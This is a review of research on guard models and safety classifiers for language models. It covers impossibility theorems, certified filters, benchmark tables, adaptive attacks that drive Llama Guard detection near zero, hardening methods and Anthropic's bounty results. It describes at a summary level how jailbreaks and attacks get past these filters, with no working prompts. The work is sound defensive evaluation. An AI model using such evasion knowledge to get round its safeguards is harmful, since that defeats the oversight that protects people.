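Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to start with a number *r*, square it *t* times, and after each squaring keep only the remainder from dividing by *n*. The result is

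*r^(2^t) mod n*

With *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 10, someone who knows only these numbers has to square ten times modulo 33, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Adding (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder, so he can reduce the exponent from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If *n* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors with today's computers. Using many computers at once doesn't seem to help, since each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

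Ball and colleagues construct a language model that looks for a time-lock puzzle hidden in each prompt, solves it and carries out the request locked inside. If such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, any prompt filter that runs much faster than this model lacks the time to solve them, so it can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

The theorem shows only that such a language model could exist, not that any chatbot in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

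Another result covers a model that shares a secret key with the attacker. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, even a filter with far more computing time than this model can't find the harmful prompts. This would matter most to an operator who puts a guard model around a language model from an untrusted developer.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters also holds for filters with more computing time than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on weapon instructions in plain English. It is more relevant to future systems whose advice people can't properly evaluate.

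Linear probes fall outside these theorems, which cover only filters without access to the model's internals. The constructed model must recover the hidden request before following it, so its activations might reveal the request, but nobody has proved that a probe would find it. The proofs by Ball and colleagues show that no external filter can be safe for every possible language model, but they don't establish how well a guard model can protect a particular one. Their conclusion that developers can't separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgement therefore seems too strong for the systems now in use.

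### A guarantee against one kind of attack

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) show in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a filter can have a mathematical guarantee if the attack is simple enough. They consider attackers who add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. In the simplest case, the attacker adds them at the end.

Their method, erase-and-check, has a classifier judge the prompt as it stands, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a maximum of *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any version. If the attacker added at most *d* tokens, one of these versions is his original prompt. A classifier that flags the original will therefore also catch the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are:

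*detection rate under attack ≥ detection rate on the original prompts*

With Llama 2 as the classifier, erase-and-check is certain to detect 92% of the harmful prompts in the test, and it let 97% of harmless prompts through when *d* was 20. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task flagged all 120 harmful test prompts. With so few prompts, however, its true miss rate could be around 2.5%. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added 20 tokens reduced this classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

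The guarantee requires many checks. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens, but only at the end of the prompt, the filter needs 21 checks. If he can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it needs about 2,000. If he can scatter up to six tokens through that prompt, it needs over 1.2 billion. Even on the short prompts in Kumar and colleagues' tests, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

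Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. With Llama 2, the method blocked about 3% of harmless prompts, while Anthropic's recent systems refuse less than 0.1% of live traffic. A faster version checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of the attacks in one test, but it doesn't offer a guarantee.

The guarantee is of limited use against today's attackers because it covers only added tokens. It doesn't apply if the attacker paraphrases the request, splits it up or adds more tokens than the limit allows. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 put the whole request into code, and deleting tokens from such a prompt would not recover the original request.

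## How open-weight guard models fare in tests

Open-weight guard models are the easiest to test, because anyone can download them and run them on any text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Each model was given the same 1,445 English prompts, 935 that it should block and 510 that it should allow. The models judged only prompts, not answers, so the results apply to guard models used as input classifiers.

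| Guard model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
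| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% |

Because 64.7% of the prompts were harmful, a program that blocked everything would have been right more often than seven of the ten models. The weakest model was right barely more often than a program that blocked nothing, which would have been right 35.3% of the time. Even the best model missed 18% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones.

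Young found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were more accurate than the larger ones, and suggests that small models may generalise better. But the small version of Llama Guard 3 may simply be stricter, as if it had a lower threshold for blocking. It blocked 58% of the harmful prompts and 36% of the harmless ones, while the large version blocked 22% and 3%.

The ShieldGemma result may depend on how the instructions are worded. When Young tested ShieldGemma-2B with seven sets of instructions, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That 20.7-point range is much wider than the eight-point gap between the two ShieldGemma sizes. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point in the same test.

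Two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard model itself writes harmful text. But systems don't normally show users what the guard model writes, so the more likely danger is that the software finds no verdict and lets the prompt through. An operator can prevent this by blocking any prompt that doesn't get a verdict.

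Replies that Young's program could not read as a verdict make his results harder to interpret. He gives two miss rates for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, 12.5% and about 50%, perhaps because the lower one leaves out these replies.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Young wrote 145 of the prompts for the study, and the other 1,300 came from published collections. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. All the models did worse on the new prompts, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that scores on public test sets are misleading, and that operators should choose guard models by how well they generalise.

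However, the comparison is flawed because, by Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard model that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it will score better on the published set even if it is equally bad at recognising harmful prompts in both.

His totals are detailed enough to work out roughly how each model did on harmful prompts alone. The ranges below are there because he doesn't report which of the ten new harmless prompts each model got right:

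| Guard model | Reported drop in accuracy | Published harmful prompts blocked | New harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop is real and very large for the three most accurate models. LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, because the model recognised both kinds of harmful prompt about equally poorly.

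The table also weakens Young's advice to prefer models with a small drop. The two Granite models caught about the same share of the new harmful prompts, but the one with the small drop blocked 34% of all harmless prompts, compared with 12% for the other. A model can have a small drop just because it was never good at the familiar prompts.

It is less clear why the best models did so badly on the new prompts. They may have seen the published prompts, or very similar ones, in training. Young says he can't prove this, and that the new prompts may instead be a different kind of text. Many of the new prompts present a request as part of someone's business or research, and the models misclassified 97% of those with a business setting.

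Some of the new prompts are also hardly harmful. In one, a customer asks a company to accept a late return because of a death in the family. In another, a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, which is a request for ordinary safety advice. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model's policy about violence and weapons would not cover a late return, so part of the drop probably reflects a difference in policy. Young also expected the prompts to be difficult when writing them, and there are so few that the margin of error is about eight points.

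Even so, familiarity with the test prompts probably makes some difference, because developers keep using the same few public collections. The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* include OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that language models often refuse. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard model trained on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Its developers measured its false alarms on other sets, but a later comparison of the two models on OR-Bench would give DARWIN's model an advantage.

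One remedy is to write new test items, though they only stay new until somebody trains on them. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares 33 systems from 17 developers on datasets built by its own researchers, none of whom sells guard models. The researchers paraphrased the machine-written items because a guard model might otherwise recognise the style of the language model that produced them instead of the harm.

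### Guard models around a working chatbot

Young's test shows how often a guard model gives the wrong verdict, but an attacker also has to get a useful answer from the protected model. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by placing guard models around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 14 billion parameters. Each guard model checked both inputs and outputs and was smaller than the model it protected.

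McKenzie and colleagues used two sets of harmful questions. StrongREJECT has 313 questions on subjects ranging from illegal goods to disinformation. ClearHarm focuses on the most serious dangers and leaves out dual-use questions, which have legitimate as well as harmful purposes.

They then ran three published attacks, called PAP, ReNeLLM and Best-of-N, none of which was designed against these guard models. Each attack made several attempts at a question, for example 40 with PAP, and succeeded if any attempt produced an answer that a judging program gave the highest rating for harm. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

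| Guard model | StrongREJECT: PAP | StrongREJECT: ReNeLLM | StrongREJECT: Best-of-N | ClearHarm: PAP | ClearHarm: ReNeLLM | ClearHarm: Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 76 | 25 | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 77 | 42 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 41 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 100 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 33 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
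| Gemma 2, prompted | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guard models helped in almost every case, but sometimes very little. Llama Guard 4 reduced PAP's success rate on ClearHarm only from 99% to 84%. WildGuard made no difference against ReNeLLM on ClearHarm, although it stopped nearly all of that attack's attempts on StrongREJECT. Testing WildGuard only on StrongREJECT would not have revealed this weakness.

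McKenzie and colleagues find it worrying that most of the guard models did worse on ClearHarm, which has the more dangerous questions, than on StrongREJECT. With the PAP attack, much of the difference comes from Qwen3-14B, which was easier to jailbreak on ClearHarm even without a guard model. Llama Guard 4 let through about 88% of the PAP attacks that succeeded without a guard on StrongREJECT (57 of 65) and 85% on ClearHarm (84 of 99). With the ReNeLLM attack, the guard models themselves were weaker on ClearHarm. The success rate rose from 76% on StrongREJECT to 100% on ClearHarm without a guard, but from 1% to 42% with Llama Guard 3.

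The test conditions favoured the defenders, because McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pair of classifiers blocked 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high. By comparison, Anthropic's recent systems refuse less than 0.1% of live traffic. At a threshold that users would tolerate, all these guard models would let more attacks through.

### A prompted model beats a trained one

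The best performer in the table was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, with instructions and two worked examples in its prompt. Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the same base model, so the extra training seems to have made it perform worse in this test.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports a similar result for five specialised commercial systems. General-purpose models with a very simple prompt detected misuse better than these systems did in a test with eleven categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The researchers considered none of the five good enough for high-stakes use.

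Anthropic found the opposite. Its fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than a larger Claude model with a prompt. Both findings make sense if performance depends mostly on how closely the policy fits the test. McKenzie and colleagues instructed models to judge whether a text would help someone do harm, which is almost exactly what ClearHarm measures. ShieldGemma's training also covered very different subjects, such as profanity. Anthropic, by contrast, had trained its classifiers for the same kind of harm on which it tested them.

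An operator with a narrow concern should therefore try a well-prompted general model before adopting a published guard model, especially since the test takes an afternoon. But the prompted Gemma 2 may not be cheaper to run, because it has nine billion parameters and has to process the instructions and examples every time.

### What a result of 0% is worth

McKenzie and colleagues attacked the same Gemma 2 classifiers one layer of the defence at a time and succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions. An attack they prepared without access to the target succeeded on 33%.

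The same defence scored both 0% and 71%. Researchers had designed the ready-made attacks to get past other systems. If one of these attacks fails, an attacker can't succeed just by copying it, which is useful to know because many attackers do little more than copy. But the failure shows almost nothing about how the defence would fare against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

A test with ready-made attacks is therefore more useful for rejecting a guard model than for approving one. Llama Guard 4 let through 84% of the questions under an attack that took no special effort, which is enough to show that it shouldn't guard dangerous knowledge by itself. A guard model that lets through 0% still needs to be tested against stronger attacks.

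The classifiers behind the 0% result still gave some protection. Without them, PAP alone succeeded on 99% of the questions. An attacker who faced them needed more time and computing power and still got fewer answers.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports the same pattern for single guard models. The researchers first attacked only the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 recognised all of the altered prompts as harmful, and Llama Guard 4 recognised about 92%. When the researchers also aimed the attack at lowering the guard model's score, with the same computing budget, the detection rate fell to 2% for Llama Guard 3 and zero for Llama Guard 4. The attack needs the guard models' weights, but these are public.

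Llama Guard 3's perfect score in the first half of the experiment is also hard to reconcile with Young's test, where its eight-billion-parameter version blocked only 22% of harmful prompts. Differences between the test sets probably explain some of the gap. Several of Young's prompts tell a chatbot to drop its rules without asking for anything harmful, so a guard model that judges content has nothing to flag.

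### Looking for holes without an attacker

Every attack tests a guard model on particular texts, so an untested text could still get through. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking a whole region of possible inputs at once.

The method works on the numbers that represent a text inside the classifier. Its researchers draw a box around the values that harmful examples take, then ask whether everything in the box scores above the threshold. If the last step of the classifier is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, as in a linear probe, the answer is easy to calculate. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so it is enough to find the lowest sum in the box:

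*lowest logit = b + Σ min(wᵢ × lowᵢ, wᵢ × highᵢ)*

Here *lowᵢ* and *highᵢ* are the edges of the box for activation *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. If the lowest logit is above the threshold, no text whose activations lie in the box can get through.

An invented classifier has two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −1. One harmful example has activations (1, 0), which gives a logit of 1 and a score of 0.73. Another has activations (3, 2), which gives a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches both. But the smallest box around them also contains the point (1, 2), where the logit is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the classifier would miss a harmful example there.

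The researchers trained three classifiers to recognise toxic language, the largest of them from Llama-3.1-8B, and found holes in all three with every way of drawing the boxes. A box contains many combinations of activations, and some may not correspond to any text that a person could write. In the invented example, (1, 2) is dangerous only if some harmful text produces those values. So the method can prove that a region is safe, but when it finds a hole, someone still has to discover whether an attacker could use it. The researchers did not check any of the published guard models.

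### Attempts to harden guard models

An obvious remedy for guard models that fail on altered text is to train them on it. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for Llama Guard in *Gamma-Guard*, with very little extra computation. They first looked at how an attack changes the model's verdict. In Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers, the verdicts on the attacked and original texts were almost the same until layer 27, then diverged sharply in the last five layers. However, the representations of the words had already shifted slightly at the beginning.

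Lv and colleagues therefore add a small network near the input that learns to undo the shift:

*corrected representation = x + γ × Δ(x)*

The vector *x* represents the text, Δ is the small network's correction, and γ scales that correction. Training starts with γ at or near zero, so the hardened model at first behaves like the original. Similar corrections at regular intervals in later layers help keep the model's attention on the important words. The additions make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters and slow it down by about 2%.

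They trained the additions on only 600 examples, half of them attacked, and tested the result with 12 published attacks on three sets of text. The table shows the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, with the attack figures averaged over all 12 attacks:

| Test set | Original model, attacked text | Hardened model, attacked text | Hardened model, unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 92% |
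| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 92% |

Lv and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from at most 5% to about 95%, which is roughly right for BeaverTails but overstates the gain on AdvBench. Attacks that rewrote whole sentences remained the hardest to detect. Against one of these, the hardened model was right only 66% of the time on AdvBench.

On unaltered text, the hardened model was eight points less accurate than the original, Llama Guard 3, which scored 100%. That perfect score is partly due to the labels, which Lv and colleagues accepted only when Llama Guard 3, an OpenAI moderation service and a human check all agreed. Llama Guard 3 could therefore hardly be wrong, and the test couldn't show whether the hardened model had corrected any of its mistakes.

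Lv and colleagues don't say whether the eight points are misses or false alarms, which matters to an operator. If half the texts were harmless and all the new errors were false alarms, the hardened model would block 16% of harmless text, inconveniencing ordinary users to stop a few attackers. If the new errors were all misses, ordinary users wouldn't notice, but an attacker could get some harmful requests through simply by asking.

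Lv and colleagues also varied the number of corrections. With only the correction near the input, the model was right 58–72% of the time under five of the attacks and 94% of the time on unaltered text. Adding corrections in every fifth layer changed these figures to 94–98% and 92%. Correcting every layer made the model no more robust and lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by another two points.

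*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to Llama Guard. It turns disguised prompts back into plain English before the guard model reads them, and it lightly fine-tunes the model on jailbreaks, which adds about four million parameters to the original eight billion. Some of the researchers work for Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses a language model to answer customers and wanted to protect it.

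DecipherGuard, which adds a deciphering step and fine-tuning to Llama Guard, blocked 92.1% of 18,790 jailbreaks made by applying ten published attacks to 1,879 harmful prompts. The original Llama Guard, the best of the existing systems in the test, blocked 57.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, which raised the rate to 91.7% on its own. Deciphering alone raised it to about 76%, but added less than half a point on top of fine-tuning.

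To account for false alarms, Yang and colleagues report a combined score, the geometric mean of the share of jailbreaks blocked and, apparently, the share of safe prompts let through:

*combined score = √(jailbreaks blocked × safe prompts let through)*

The published scores imply that Llama Guard let through about 99.9% of the safe prompts before the fine-tuning and 99.1% after it. That would be a small drop, but the safe prompts were everyday instructions, few of which are likely to resemble a harmful request. DecipherGuard's combined score of 96.4% doesn't fit with it blocking 92.1% of the jailbreaks, because even with no false alarms the score would be √0.921, or 96.0%. One of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

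Neither hardening study reports a test against an adaptive attacker. Lv and colleagues trained and tested on the same three sets of text and describe no attack designed against the finished model. Yang and colleagues chose attacks that need no feedback from the system. Their deciphering step undoes three disguises, all among the ten attacks tested, and an attacker who knew this would use a different one. Given that Llama Guard 3 fell from 100% to 2%, a score of 92% or 94% against known attacks is weak evidence that either hardened model would resist a new one.

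*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that training a guard model against known families of attack cut the attacks' success rate from 69% to about 1%. This result covers only the families the researchers had listed.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* tests its detector, LADE, against an adaptive attack by someone who knows every part of LADE, including its threshold. LADE judges a prompt by the probabilities that the protected model gives to possible first words of its answer. Under this attack, it still recognised 24 of the 50 harmful prompts. WildGuard recognised 11, and none of the other guard models recognised more than one.

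They think LADE did better because its verdict and the chatbot's answer depend on the same network. An attacker can work on a separate guard model's verdict and the chatbot's answer more or less independently, but to fool LADE he has to change the chatbot's first-word probabilities and still get it to give a harmful answer. The same reasoning would favour linear probes, which also read the protected model. But LADE missed more than half of the 50 prompts, and with so few prompts its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 62%.

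## How the guard systems of large developers fare in tests

Outsiders can't download the guard models of the large AI companies and test them in private, as Young did with open-weight ones. They have to attack the product through the company's service, and the company can ban them. Most published results therefore come from tests that the developer organised, paid for or at least allowed. Anthropic has published figures for several generations of its classifiers, so readers can check for improvement from one to the next.

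### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers in three ways:

| | Automated evaluation | Bounty programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Chemical weapons |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Attackers | A program | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
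| Effort | About 10,000 prompts | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Result | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| Paid to participants | – | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the automated evaluation, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues had first removed every prompt that failed against a model without safety training. They also counted an attack as successful if the answer covered only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer and at least two harmful ones. Both choices raise the measured success rate, which makes 4.4% more impressive. But the test used prepared prompts, so it didn't measure how well the classifiers withstand an attacker who changes approach after a refusal.

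Anthropic tested its classifiers in a bounty programme run with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. It counted participants as active if they had sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The task was to get all ten test questions answered with one jailbreak, for up to $15,000. Participants got help that a real attacker would not. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers in their first submission were detailed enough and let them try again.

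None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded answer, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all his reports.

"Over 3,000 hours" is a conservative figure. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on participants' self-reported working hours.

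The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is a bigger problem. The bounty programme therefore showed that classifiers can withstand universal jailbreaks if the operator accepts too many false alarms for practical use. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version for the same topics that refused about 1.74% of traffic. It stopped more of the recorded attacks than the prototype had, but the bounty participants never got to attack it.

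Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' recorded prompts against several versions of the system, which shows how much each part contributed. With only Claude's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers.

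### Weak points outside the classifiers

One report in the bounty programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had worked correctly. A programming error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the classifier flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found more such bugs in later systems and advise developers to test the whole service, since even a perfect classifier is useless if the software doesn't act on its output.

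According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in how Anthropic graded answers. Some reworded the questions until they looked harmless, and others obtained very long answers that collected points because of their length. Many high-scoring answers were therefore less useful than their scores suggest. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation, but it fits the gap between the results at half detail and at full detail.

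Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success would be worth to someone following a long procedure. They assumed that he gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps, like the best participant, and only partial information for the rest. If the steps are independent, his chance of getting detailed answers for all *N* of them is

*0.6ᴺ*

which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for 20. They call the model illustrative, and it leaves out what an attacker would do next. If he lacks four answers out of ten, he can concentrate on those four or look for them somewhere else.

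### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions in order. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer himself. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

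Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. On the other hand, a determined attacker has more than a week, and Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day.

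The grader, itself a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that correcting these errors would have changed 0.26% of all grading results. It also regraded the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

In its 2026 summary, Anthropic writes that one universal jailbreak came from "a bug bounty program". This must mean the public challenge, since the earlier bounty programme produced none.

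### Eight questions and four systems

For their 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems in separate bounty campaigns, again with HackerOne's help. Anthropic paid rewards of up to $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets more than five of the eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. To set this standard, Anthropic had an unguarded model answer each question, and a language model turned these answers into a list of the important points. For example, if the unguarded model's answers to a question scored eight points, a participant's answer needed at least four.

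Some systems faced far more attempts than others, so Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare them by the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt. They count only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their prompts blocked, because some people had apparently joined to use Claude for free.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
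| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system were universal jailbreaks. The people who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found one for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

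The result for the cascade of two language models is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak of the cascade got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. For the other three systems, they report whether a jailbreak reached half that detail. A jailbreak that reached half the detail on every question would therefore count as universal for those three systems but not for the cascade.

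Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that the programme's participants had missed in 569,000 attempts. The tests behind the other results may also have missed jailbreaks that more skilled attackers could find. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't say who found these jailbreaks.

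### How much the ranking proves

The rates in the table fall from 1.87 to 0.51, but chance could account for some of the differences because the rates are based on only 21 vulnerabilities.

Take the first two systems. Together they had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 attempts, and 24.5% of those attempts were against the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier, which would have 3.7 of the 15 on average. The chance that it would have *k* or fewer of *n* vulnerabilities is

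*Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k*

where *p* is its share of the attempts and *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The same calculation works for other pairs:

| Comparison | Result | Chance of a result at least this good if the systems were equally robust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier and separate classifiers | 2 of 15 | 25% |
| Last system and separate classifiers | 1 of 14 | 15% |
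| Last system and cascade of two language models | 1 of 6 | 51% |
| All three newer systems and separate classifiers | 8 of 21 | 4.5% |

None of the first three comparisons is strong evidence of a difference, but the fourth is stronger. All three newer systems read the answer together with the prompt, so it makes sense to group them, and as a group they are probably more robust than the separate classifiers. The figures don't show which of the three is best. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the last system's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, and the upper end is worse than the rate measured for the oldest system.

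The absence of universal jailbreaks in tests of the newest system is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable to them, there would still be a 37% chance that all four were found in the oldest, because it faced more attempts. The result is compatible with a true rate of one universal jailbreak every 580 hours, since a 1,736-hour test would then find none about 5% of the time.

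Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the last system had the longest minimum discovery time for a high-risk vulnerability, at 30 hours. But that system had only one such find. If both systems were equally hard to break and their discovery times came from the same distribution, a single find would still be slower than the quickest of 13 finds in 13 cases out of 14.

These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which can't be quite right. In the last campaign, participants made about 114 attempts per hour, so many of them probably used scripts or repeated small variations. One patient person with a good idea may also find several vulnerabilities in one campaign and none in the next. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

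The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the cascade of two language models, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading lists, to practise on. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, reduced them for narrower ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. More practice and better incentives should have helped the attackers, so the two later systems are probably better than their rates suggest. But the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones, and the protected models differed too.

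The newest system did about as well as the other two systems that read whole exchanges, as far as anyone can tell from so few vulnerabilities, and it used far less computation. The case for it therefore doesn't depend on its having the lowest rate.

### How long outside experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a check on the developers' own results. Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily. Since its testers have broken every system so far, the useful information is how long it took them. Its report and Davies' talk give the following times:

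| Comparison | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| The same system, on biological misuse and on other harmful subjects | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Recent systems from different companies | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold improvement, but only the newer system required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop one.

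The second row matters most to anyone who wants to rely on a guard model. Companies train some classifiers for a narrow range of subjects, and one that detects content about biological weapons gives little protection against anything else. A system can therefore do very well in its developer's published tests and still produce something offensive for anyone who spends ten minutes on it. Davies thinks this explains why company reports and social media posts give such different impressions. AISI also found that some harmful requests got an answer without a jailbreak, even within the protected subjects.

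The times above are for human attackers. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It was also the first to succeed against GPT-5's input classifier without human starting material. The attack took months to develop and used accounts that were exempt from bans.

AISI still considers safeguards worthwhile, because delay is valuable in itself. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities that only a few well-guarded systems have today will eventually be available in unguarded ones. Until then, strong safeguards on the leading systems can give governments and companies time to prepare. This argument holds even if guard models sometimes fail, as long as they stay hard to break for a few years.

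### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also checks exchanges in two steps, but its first check is simpler than Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's reports on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent (a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user), a fast classifier first decides whether the text is about a dangerous subject such as biology. If it is, a model that needs more computation examines it. Anthropic's first classifier instead checks for signs that somebody is trying to get harmful help.

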